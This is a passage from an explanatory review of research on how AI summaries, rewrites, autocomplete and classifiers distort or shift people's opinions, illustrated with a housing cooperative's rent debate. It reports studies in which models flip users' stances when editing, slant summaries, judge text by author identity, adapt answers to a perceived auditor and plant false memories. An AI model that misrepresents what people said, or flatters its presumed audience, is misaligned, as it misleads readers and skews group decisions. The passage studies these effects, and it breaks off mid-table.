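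The cause is less certain. The analysis adjusts for when people spoke but not how. If left-of-center members made more concrete proposals in these debates, a neutral summarizer would also have kept more of what they said. The study also has no summaries by human clerks for comparison.

The models also represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, though this effect was smaller than that of speaking order. It appeared even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations had already lost something, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. They also acknowledge that their similarity measure is less reliable for these languages.

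### Polishing a post

The network simulations in the previous section used edits from an audit of nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked these models either to improve a Twitter post or to turn an argument from the web into a post, while preserving the user's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 contested topics.

The researchers built five classifiers for each topic to score a text's stance. Each classifier converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether those numbers are closer to the average supportive text or the average opposing one. The stance score is a weighted average of the five results. It put 87 percent of the Twitter posts and 90 percent of the web arguments on the same side as human labelers had. For each topic, the researchers took equal numbers of supportive and opposing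 posts where enough existed, and measured how far editing moved their stance scores.

Gemma 3 12B moved Twitter posts toward support for feminism, legal abortion, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Atheism was the only topic on which it moved posts toward opposition. Models from the other families mostly leaned in the same directions, although the bias was too small to distinguish from chance for a few combinations of model and topic. Party politics doesn't easily explain a tendency to favor both Clinton and Trump. It may be because models asked to make a post more engaging write something upbeat, and an upbeat post about a politician reads as support.

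The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic. The stance of these statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the editing bias, and so accounted for about a sixth of the variation in that bias. The models wrote favorably about atheism but shifted other people's posts against it when editing them. In one example, a user had argued that God is impossible because miracles are impossible. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this to say that calling miracles impossible limits God's power. A cooperative would therefore learn little about how a model would edit its members' comments on rent by asking the model for its own opinion.

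Tsirtsis and colleagues left edited posts out of their main estimates if they ended up on the opposite side from the original, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. They report these flips separately, and the table gives the percentage of posts that changed sides with two of the models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, support to opposition | Gemma 3 12B, opposition to support | GPT-5.6 Luna, support to opposition | GPT-5.6 Luna, opposition to support |
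|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

On the first four topics, both models flipped posts mostly in the same direction, but the other model did so 1.5 to 4 times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. On atheism, GPT-5.6 Luna flipped few posts, mostly in the opposite direction. The models also differ in size and age, so their providers alone may not explain the difference.

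Models probably reverse some opinions because they take jokes literally. One user called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote the post as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice, with a hashtag calling for climate action.

A deployer can change a model's bias through its instructions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to Gemma's instructions, its edits shifted toward that viewpoint. For example, the tilt toward abortion rights weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

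They found a real case of this on the social network X, which has a button that asks the language model Grok to explain a post. X publishes the button's instructions, so the researchers gave them to Grok with 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They ran each post five times and got three claims per answer, 1,170 in all. For posts that supported abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims backed the post and 10 percent contradicted it. For posts that opposed them, more than half of the claims backed the post and 4 percent contradicted it.

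The researchers traced the difference to one guideline, which asks for "truthful and based insights" and for challenges to mainstream narratives where necessary. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The sample is small and contains only posts from 2016 on one topic.

### When a model reads the stance back

One person can also use an AI to write a message and another can use it to interpret that message. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the sender's position survives. They gave a model a proposition, such as raising the fuel tax, and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of at most 100 words for that stance. In a separate call, with no memory of the first, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five stances it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times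 for each stance on 112 propositions.

The results for each proposition form a transition matrix, a table with one row for each original stance and one column for each stance the second call might choose. Each cell gives the probability that the row's stance becomes the column's stance. If nothing changed, the diagonal cells, where the two stances match, would all be 1. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal, and random guessing would give 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 in its default setup. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.686, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.593. "Stance drift" here means a change within a single exchange, not a lasting change in anybody's values.

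Three patterns accounted for most of the changes. *Polarization* turns a moderate stance into a strong stance on the same side. *Deviation from neutrality* moves a neutral message to one side. *Flipping* moves a message from one side to the other. With GPT-5.4, polarization was by far the most common.

Suppose 100 members of the cooperative send their views on income-based rent through GPT-5.4, and the model treats this topic as it treats the average topic among the 112.

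| Original stance | Members | Keep their stance | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 10 | 10.0 | Almost no change |
| Agree | 40 | 5.9 | 31.1 become "agree strongly", 3.0 end up opposed |
| Neutral | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 end up on one side or the other |
| Disagree | 30 | 4.1 | 25.9 become "disagree strongly" |
| Disagree strongly | 10 | 9.8 | 0.1 soften, 0.1 end up in favor |

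Only about 37 of the 100 members' stances come through unchanged. The number of members with strong views rises from 20 to at least 77, so a mostly moderate cooperative now looks sharply divided. The balance between the sides changes less. Supporters led opponents by 50 to 40, and their lead shrinks from 10 to between 1 and 7, depending on which way the neutral members go. A committee that only wanted to know which side was ahead would probably still get the right answer, but one looking for a compromise would be badly misled.

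The figure of 37 is much lower than the preservation rate of 0.593 because that rate weights all five stances equally, and 70 of these members hold the two stances that GPT-5.4 preserves worst. If every member of a group held strong views, almost all of their stances would stay the same.

This may not be entirely the model's fault, since the instructions did not specify how much milder "agree" should sound than "agree strongly", and a person asked for a short argument might also write a forceful one. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether to abandon AI. All 20 arguments that were supposed to express "disagree" sounded that way to most of these readers, but GPT-5.4 rated every one as "disagree strongly", so the distortion came from how the model read them. When GPT-5.4 was supposed to "agree" that AI should be abandoned, the error was in the writing.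 Most of the readers took all 20 of those arguments as disagreement, and one of them begins "AI should not be abandoned".

Individual readers matched the majority verdict 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favors the readers, because each reader's vote helped determine the majority verdict. It also covers only one proposition, which is an unusual one for an AI to argue. Errors in reading are the more relevant kind for the cooperative, because its members wrote their own comments.

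Most of the fixes Liu and colleagues tried did little. With the small model GPT-4o Mini, they shuffled the answer options, supplied worked examples, had the model pick the stance in words before giving a letter, and told it to check its answer. The rate began at 0.570 and stayed between about 0.56 and 0.59. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer raised its rate from 0.593 to 0.637. Letting it also reason for longer before answering raised the rate to 0.775.

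With that last setup, about 74 of the 100 members would keep their stance instead of 37. But neutral messages stayed neutral only 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent with the reviewer instruction alone. Because reasoning improved the results, the findings may not carry over to newer models or to settings that allow more reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran all their tests between January and March 2026.

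### The same words from a different author

A model that counts favorable comments for a committee should classify them by their content, but the names attached to them may also affect the result. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They used LLMs to repeat a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which human coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Some versions of the statements named no party and others inserted one of four, so "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could be attributed to the Greens on the left or to the Freedom Party on the far right.

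Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, labeled every version of all 200 statements. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party. Naming the Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely and made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Party names had changed the human coders' labels only for these two parties, but they changed the models' labels for the center-left and center-right parties too. The effects were also larger for the models. In the analysis that matches the human study most closely, naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 46 points for the models and 22 for the human coders.

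Using the party name is acceptable for some tasks. A "modern and objective" policy could mean almost anything, and knowing that the Freedom Party wrote the phrase helps a reader guess its meaning. A historian trying to work out what a party intended would want the model to use the name, but a committee counting support would want it to classify identical sentences from two members the same way, regardless of the members' reputations.

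The models in this experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) later found a similar problem with nationality. Four models rated how far they agreed with various texts, and their agreement fell when the researchers attributed the same text to a person from China. This happened with OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a Mistral model and a model from DeepSeek, which is itself a Chinese company.

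The obvious remedy is to remove the names before giving the comments to the model. That is easy for a list of authors but harder when people name each other in the text. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) studies how models classify a sentence's sentiment toward a particular politician, and reports that even invented names are difficult to make completely neutral. A cooperative could replace names with "member 12" or "a neighbor", but this would make some comments harder to follow.

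### Measuring one model with another

Nearly all of these audits use a classifier or a second language model to do the scoring, because people can't read thousands of summaries. The scoring model's errors then become part of the result.

The effect of a classifier's errors depends on how they are distributed between the two sides. Given 50 supportive and 50 opposing comments, a classifier that recognizes 95 percent of supportive comments but only 80 percent of opposing ones would, on average, label 47.5 supportive comments and 10 opposing ones as supportive. It would therefore report about 58 percent support in an evenly divided group, and an auditor might blame the summary for a tilt that the classifier created. A classifier that was 87 percent accurate on both sides would report the correct 50 percent, but it would understate the majority's lead in an unevenly divided group.

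Comparing each text before and after editing, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, removes some of this error. But the comparison works only if the classifier is equally accurate on human and AI writing, and they tuned theirs on human writing. Random mistakes would produce flips in both directions, so they can't explain why Gemma flipped 61 percent of anti-feminist posts and almost no feminist ones. A classifier that scores a polite tone as support could explain part of that difference. Some of the scores in their examples look doubtful. In one tweet, someone worries about ending up as a vicar. The classifiers scored it as opposing atheism, and scored a livelier version as opposing it more strongly. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with human participants.

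Using a large language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave several models the same instructions as its human judges, and their ratings never correlated with the human ones above 0.4. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and people read stance differently, which is a reason for caution about Tsirtsis and colleagues' use of GPT-5.4 to classify Grok's claims about abortion. Their task was easier than telling "disagree" from "disagree strongly", though, because they gave the model 15 labeled examples and only three categories to choose from.

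Audits that question models directly are also hard to interpret because the answers depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six leading models on three political questionnaires, varying only what the asker said about themselves. All six leaned left when the asker revealed nothing, but their answers shifted with the asker's stated identity. Such audits therefore partly measure how a model adapts to its presumed audience. The treasurer's summary could be slanted in the same way, although the study tested questionnaires, not summaries.

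Even a perfect measurement of the text would not show how it affects readers, and the largest changes are not necessarily the most influential. If an AI rewrote a member's comment against income-based rent as a comment in favor, the member would probably notice and delete it. A change from 0.6 to 0.7 is easier to miss, and in the network models, repeated conversation can enlarge a bias of that size. But readers may discount a summary they know an AI wrote, or skim past the biased sentence.

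## Experiments on individuals who read or write with AI

Researchers test whether readers discount a biased summary or skim past it by randomly giving people different versions of a text or a writing tool, then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version. Researchers often express this difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. At a d of 0.25, about 60 percent of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if the version made no difference.

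An AI text could change what a member of a housing cooperative thinks of income-based rent in several ways. It might give the member new information, such as a figure on local pensions. It might emphasize some familiar facts and play down others. It might suggest a sentence that the member writes and then comes to believe. Or it might alter the member's memory of what people said at the last meeting. The remedy depends on the mechanism, since checking a summary for factual errors would not catch slanted framing.

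### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. A fifth of the participants, the control group, saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

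The table gives values of d. Positive numbers mean a shift toward the summary's side, and an asterisk marks a result that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs. none | Harm summary vs. none | Benefit summary, top vs. middle | Harm summary, top vs. middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
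| View on restricting it by policy | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The two kinds of summary each moved people by nearly 0.4 points on the six-point attitude scale, in opposite directions, so people who saw the same twelve results ended up almost 0.8 points apart on average, depending on which summary they saw. Placement had a smaller effect. Moving the summary from the middle to the top strengthened its influence on attitudes, but not measurably on intentions or policy views.

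Xu and colleagues tested the benefit and harm summaries together and concluded from this that the summaries shifted all three outcomes. Taken separately, the benefit summaries clearly changed only attitudes. The difference between the two kinds of summary was small enough to be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that harms persuade better than benefits.

The summaries contained only information from the results, so the AI did not persuade anyone by adding facts. But people with a summary spent no more time on the page than people without one, which suggests that they read less of the rest of the page. Someone who would have scrolled past a result about childhood asthma may have learned about it from the summary. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of framing from the effect of information that was new to the reader. A long comment thread poses the same problem, because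 members who read the summary first may never reach the comments it left out.

Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes of people who said they knew little about the topic, and of people who trusted AI. But participants rated their knowledge and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced those ratings too. They also said whether they had seen a summary and how useful it was, but Xu and colleagues don't report whether anyone felt influenced by it.

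People may be poor judges of how much AI influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had both user reviews and an AI summary, and they generally ranked the summary as less influential than the reviews. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it higher, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. These participants were already skeptical of AI, so advice to be skeptical would have told them little.

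Consumer choices can shift much more. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research in which people said they would buy a product 84 percent of the time after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52 percent after reading the original reviews. The 84 percent figure is a poor guide to how an ordinary summary would affect a dispute about rent, because it applies only to positive summaries and few shoppers have a settled view of a gadget they have never owned.

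### A slant that nobody requested

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the summaries were one-sided because the researchers asked for them to be. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compares bias that a user requests with "latent" bias, which a model acquires in training and shows without a request.

The 1,912 American participants read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of Ethnic Studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, while others read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they prompted it with political opinions based on survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After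 each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | d compared with Wikipedia | Shift by readers' own politics, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | No clear shift in any group |
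| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | Liberals 0.21, moderates 0.18, conservatives 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | Conservatives −0.17, no clear shift in the others |

The default version moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. GPT-4o also tended to frame similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way, even without being told to write as a historian. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative version may have persuaded fewer people because the request conflicted with the model's leaning.

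The default result matters most for a committee that simply asks for a summary, but it is also the least secure. If the four groups were about equal in size, an experiment like this would detect a true effect of 0.14 only about 60 percent of the time. Shu and colleagues found no clear effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Small subgroups make a real effect easy to miss, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each of them. The effect can't be zero in every group and positive overall, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with more people.

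Because the baseline is Wikipedia, the numbers measure distance from Wikipedia's summaries rather than from neutrality. GPT-4o's default may be even-handed if those summaries lean conservative, but it leans further than the table suggests if they lean liberal. Accurate summaries can also mention different facts, so new information may have contributed to the result along with framing. Shu and colleagues do not report whether readers noticed a slant.

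Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. The researchers chose little-known events because people have few fixed opinions about them. Karell would have expected no effect for the September 11 attacks.

Small shifts can still decide a close vote. If the 100 members' views of income-based rent formed a bell curve, with exactly half in favor, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would win over about ten members, and a shift of 0.14 about six. These figures are probably too high for the cooperative, because its members know what they earn and what they pay, which makes the rent rule more like a familiar topic such as September 11 than an unfamiliar one such as a strike in 1919.

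### Words that people write themselves

Autocomplete can influence people before they have finished forming an opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, introduced the design that later researchers built on. They asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. The control group wrote without help. Everyone else had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Some participants got suggestions arguing that social media is good for society, and others got suggestions arguing that it is bad.

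Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterward. Jakesch and colleagues put the survey's main question, about social media, after other questions to reduce the risk that participants would give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

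When participants argued strongly for one view, GPT-3's suggestions began to follow theirs, despite a hidden instruction at the start to take a particular side. The researchers therefore inserted another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without a similar instruction, an everyday assistant might mostly help people say what they had already begun to say. That could strengthen existing opinions, but it would not move everyone in the same direction.

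Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes two experiments in which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work with 2,582 people. In one, people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some had autocomplete that favored testing, some had no suggestions, and some saw a list of pro-testing arguments that the AI had written beforehand. The list changed attitudes less than the autocomplete did. The other experiment covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for felons. The suggestions leaned liberal on two topics and conservative on the other two, and attitudes moved toward the position the suggestions favored on each topic.

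Biased AI autocomplete shifted participants' attitudes by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own attitudes had changed. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realize AI is pushing them to think a certain way.

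The list contained similar arguments, so access to the arguments can't fully explain the effect of autocomplete. Williams-Ceci points to decades of psychological research showing that writing down a position can change the writer's attitude. That is plausible, but the autocomplete, unlike the list, also responded to what people had just typed and interrupted them while they were looking for something to say.

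Particle.news also reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Some may have put the same idea in their own words, which would still fit Williams-Ceci's explanation. Others may have been convinced just by reading the suggestions. To separate these possibilities, researchers could show people suggestions they cannot insert, or have them copy out arguments they did not choose.

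In the cooperative, autocomplete would influence the members' comments as they were being written, before any summary. A summary could then report all 64 comments faithfully and still pass on the AI's bias, because the comments would already lean toward the position its suggestions favored.

### Remembering the summary instead of the event

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether seeing an event protects people against mistakes in a summary they read later. The question applies to members who attend a general meeting and then read its AI-written minutes. Participants watched an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at an intersection, and later read a summary that was either accurate or misleading.

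The 25-second video had two versions, one with a stop sign and one with a yield sign, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Participants read the summary one or two days after watching, then took a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those whose summary named the wrong sign. Participants remembered other parts of the video well, and 96.6 percent knew whether the scene took place by day or by night.

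The researchers told some of the 331 participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. The misleading summaries distorted participants' memory equally in both cases, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Participants who trusted AI less, or were more familiar with it, were no less affected. This is evidence that readers don't automatically discount a text when they know an AI wrote it, at least for a detail they have no reason to question.

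The misleading summary caused only part of the gap of 39 percentage points, because an accurate summary also raises scores by reminding people of the right answer. The experiment had no group that took the test without a summary, so it can't separate the two effects. If 70 percent would have answered correctly without a summary, the accurate one raised the score by about 14 points and the misleading one lowered it by about 25. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a memory changed. People may have relied on the summary because they never noticed the sign, or they may have remembered the sign but decided that the written account was more reliable.

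SmarterArticles also compares the result with a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns, who showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident. Misleading information reduced their accuracy more when they received it just before the test than right after the slides. In the new experiment, the test followed the summary in the same session, so the timing probably favored a large effect.

The researchers planted the wrong sign by editing AI-written summaries. To see what mistakes AI makes unprompted, they also had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The experiment tested only the wrong sign, which is easy to accept. An omission as obvious as the collision might make a witness distrust the whole summary.

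Other experiments support the general finding. For *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident, and tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it a day later. The same team's *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) reports that errors in such a report can distort both memory and perceptions of the incident, although actively reviewing the report gave people partial protection. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which people formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones when a chatbot inserted small falsehoods into their conversations.

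A false memory can change someone's vote without changing their values. If the minutes wrongly report that the treasurer promised a cap on rent increases, a member who wants predictable rent may reasonably vote for the new rule. Correcting the minutes might restore the member's original vote if they believe the correction. But if someone's view changed because of framing or their own writing, there is no false statement to correct.

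### Warnings that failed and a warning that worked

In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that the AI was biased, either before or after they wrote. Neither the warning nor the correction reduced the shift in attitudes. The researchers had expected at least one to help, because warnings and corrections can protect people against ordinary misinformation.

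DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, got a different result with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. They exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as possible without making up evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

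- no message about bias;
- a general warning that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed;
- the same party warning, along with information about political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without a message, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The party warning reduced the fall to 0.93 points, and the version with Altman reduced it to 0.86, which is 28 percent less than without a message. The general warning made no detectable difference. Without a message, 34 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest message.

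The warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by more than 28 percent. The researchers selected people because they had just expressed one of these beliefs, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without talking to ChatGPT. If 0.2 points of the fall in each group was unrelated to the conversation, ChatGPT's true effect was 1.0 without a warning and 0.66 with one, a reduction of 34 percent, though most of the effect remained by either estimate. Measuring this would require a group that answered twice with no conversation in between.

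People who saw the strongest warning wrote more, and a language model that compared the transcripts judged them more argumentative but not more dismissive. They were also less likely to describe ChatGPT as persuasive. They could argue back in the conversation, which people can't do with autocomplete because its suggestions appear inside their own sentences.

That could explain why a warning worked in one case and not in the other, but the messages also differed. Warnings that the AI favored the opposing party worked, while the general warning failed even in a conversation. Nobody has yet tested the party warning on autocomplete users, so it is unclear whether the message or the type of task made the difference.

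The warning also had a drawback, because ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, and people who resisted it kept views that the researchers consider mistaken. Suspicion that protects a cooperative's members against a slanted summary could make them reject an accurate one. The strongest warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, so a committee that warned its members about bias in its AI might make them less willing to accept any decision that used it.

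### Why the slants are deliberate and the measurements immediate

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which way the AI would lean and made it lean strongly. Jakesch and colleagues did this to learn how much a language model could influence people, including if someone misused it. Without a deliberate slant, researchers would first have to audit the model on each topic to find out which side it favored, and the lean might be too small to have a measurable effect on anyone.

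Sample size is another reason. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, an experiment that compares two groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Xu and colleagues planned for effects of 0.20, so they wanted 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.14, like that of GPT-4o's default histories, takes about 800 per group, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 6,400. An experiment of the usual size that finds no effect therefore can't rule out a small one, which might still matter if millions of people use the same model.

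The effect also may not be proportional to the slant. If a completely one-sided summary has an effect of 0.25, a summary with a tenth of that slant might have an effect of 0.025. It might also have almost no effect, or an effect larger than 0.025, since readers are more likely to miss a mild slant.

Researchers usually measure opinions right away because it is cheap and leaves little time for anything else to influence people. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants finished the study in under five minutes. If researchers surveyed participants again weeks later, some would not come back, and the rest would have read the news and talked to friends in the meantime. But without a later survey, these experiments can show only opinion shift, not value drift.

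Dolan reports that Karell thinks small effects could build up over many uses of a chatbot, but that only further research can tell. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems learn to be more biased themselves. This makes accumulation more plausible, but the study's tasks, such as judging emotions in a face, differ from deciding what rent is fair.

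Participants in these experiments also answered questions alone, about milk, strikes or road signs, and none of the main experiments used a summary of comments by people they knew. A member of the cooperative who misremembers the treasurer's promise can ask a neighbor who was at the meeting. The neighbor may correct the mistake, or may share it after reading the same minutes.

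## Studies of AI summaries and opinion counts in online discussions

Unlike a summary of a strike or a product, a summary of what their own neighbors think also gives readers an idea of which opinion is normal. In the housing cooperative, the estimate that 60 percent of members support income-based rent may change what members write on the message board, and whether they write at all, even though it contains no argument about rent.

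*Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) explains two main reasons people follow a majority. Under normative influence, they go along to win approval or avoid rejection, like the participants in Asch's experiment who repeated a group's wrong answers. Under informational influence, they treat the majority's view as evidence that it is right. A member who reads the 60 percent figure might keep quiet to avoid an awkward conversation with her neighbors, or might suspect that they have thought of something she missed.

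Both reasons depend on what people believe the majority thinks, and these beliefs are often wrong. In *pluralistic ignorance*, people privately reject a view but go along with it because they mistakenly assume that everyone else accepts it. In a *majority illusion*, a view seems common because a few very visible people hold it. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues found, for example, that Americans greatly overestimated the share of Reddit users who had posted severely toxic comments, putting it at 43 percent on average. An accurate AI count could correct such mistakes. If three opponents of income-based rent write half the comments in the thread, a count of members would reflect the group's opinion more accurately than the comments do.

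### Percentages and narratives

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of reporting opinion to people who are about to read a discussion. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other was a short narrative summary of the arguments in the thread. The 144 participants, all from the United States, read simulated Reddit-style threads on political topics. Govers and colleagues generated six threads with the language model GPT-4.5, some civil and some toxic, in which the commenters held strong opinions for or against the topic. Participants saw the summary before the comments and had a fixed time to read.

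Comments can pull readers toward the majority even without a summary. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people in AI-simulated group chats often adjusted their stated political opinions to the dominant view. Govers and colleagues therefore needed to know whether the summaries had an effect beyond the comments' own.

People who saw opinion percentages conformed more to the majority than people who read only the comments, and their opinions moved further. Narrative summaries had the opposite effect. In polarized threads, they made the debate look more balanced than it was, and readers changed their opinions less.

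A narrative can easily create this false balance by giving both sides equal space. Whether the smaller opinion change is an improvement depends on why the majority was persuasive. Someone who would have followed the crowd blindly is better off without the majority's influence, but someone who would have noticed that most people with relevant experience were on one side has lost useful information.

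The deployer chooses between the two formats. A committee that knew most comments favored income-based rent could publish the percentage if it wanted the policy to pass, or a narrative if it wanted the policy to fail. Either way, it could use the same company's model on the same comments and would not have to publish anything false.

Participants had no reason to fear rejection by commenters they would never meet, so the percentages probably influenced them more as information than as social pressure. Members of a cooperative do meet, so they might conform more, though knowing their own rent should reduce this effect.

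Neither format significantly affected people's willingness to join the discussion, although the thread's tone did. With 144 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and people who say they would comment don't always do so.

### Better comments and less participation

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, in which people could interact in simulated social media environments with or without AI summaries of the conversation. The researchers preregistered both experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics lists the experiments among its research.

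The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. They also reduced engagement with the threads and made people's comments more similar in meaning to the summaries. Heseltine and colleagues conclude that summaries are "informational anchors", starting points that shape how people express their political arguments.

The summaries could have raised the average quality of comments in two ways. Readers who know the main arguments can respond to them instead of repeating earlier comments. The summaries may also have satisfied people who would otherwise have posted weak comments, which would raise the average even if nobody wrote any better. Random assignment shows that the summaries caused the improvement, but it doesn't separate these explanations, because people who don't comment leave nothing to rate. A committee might welcome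 either result, though in the second case it would hear from fewer members.

Greater similarity to the summary does not necessarily mean greater agreement with it. Software that compares meaning usually rates "income-based rent is fair" and "income-based rent is unfair" as similar because they concern the same thing. People may therefore have taken their topics from the summary and kept their own opinions. Adopting the summary's topics could still influence a decision. If the cooperative's first summary leaves out the hardship fund, fewer members may mention it in the next round, and a second summary could then leave it out without misrepresenting anyone.

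### Two sources of bias on Weibo

The simulated threads were short enough for an AI to read in full. On a large platform, software may first select which posts the AI reads, and this selection can introduce its own bias. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Computational Communication Research, 2026) separates the selection step from the summarization step on Weibo, a leading Chinese social media platform.

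Weibo introduced AI summaries of trending hashtags in 2024, basing each one on a small set of "reference posts". The researchers collected the summaries of 2,421 hashtags from November of that year, their 22,172 reference posts, and 644,485 posts from the seven days around each hashtag's last appearance on the trending list. The average summary drew on 9 posts out of 266. A language model scored the sentiment of every text, typically between −2 (very negative) and 2 (very positive).

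| Text | Average sentiment | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 | |
| Reference posts | 0.45 | 0.06, from choosing the posts |
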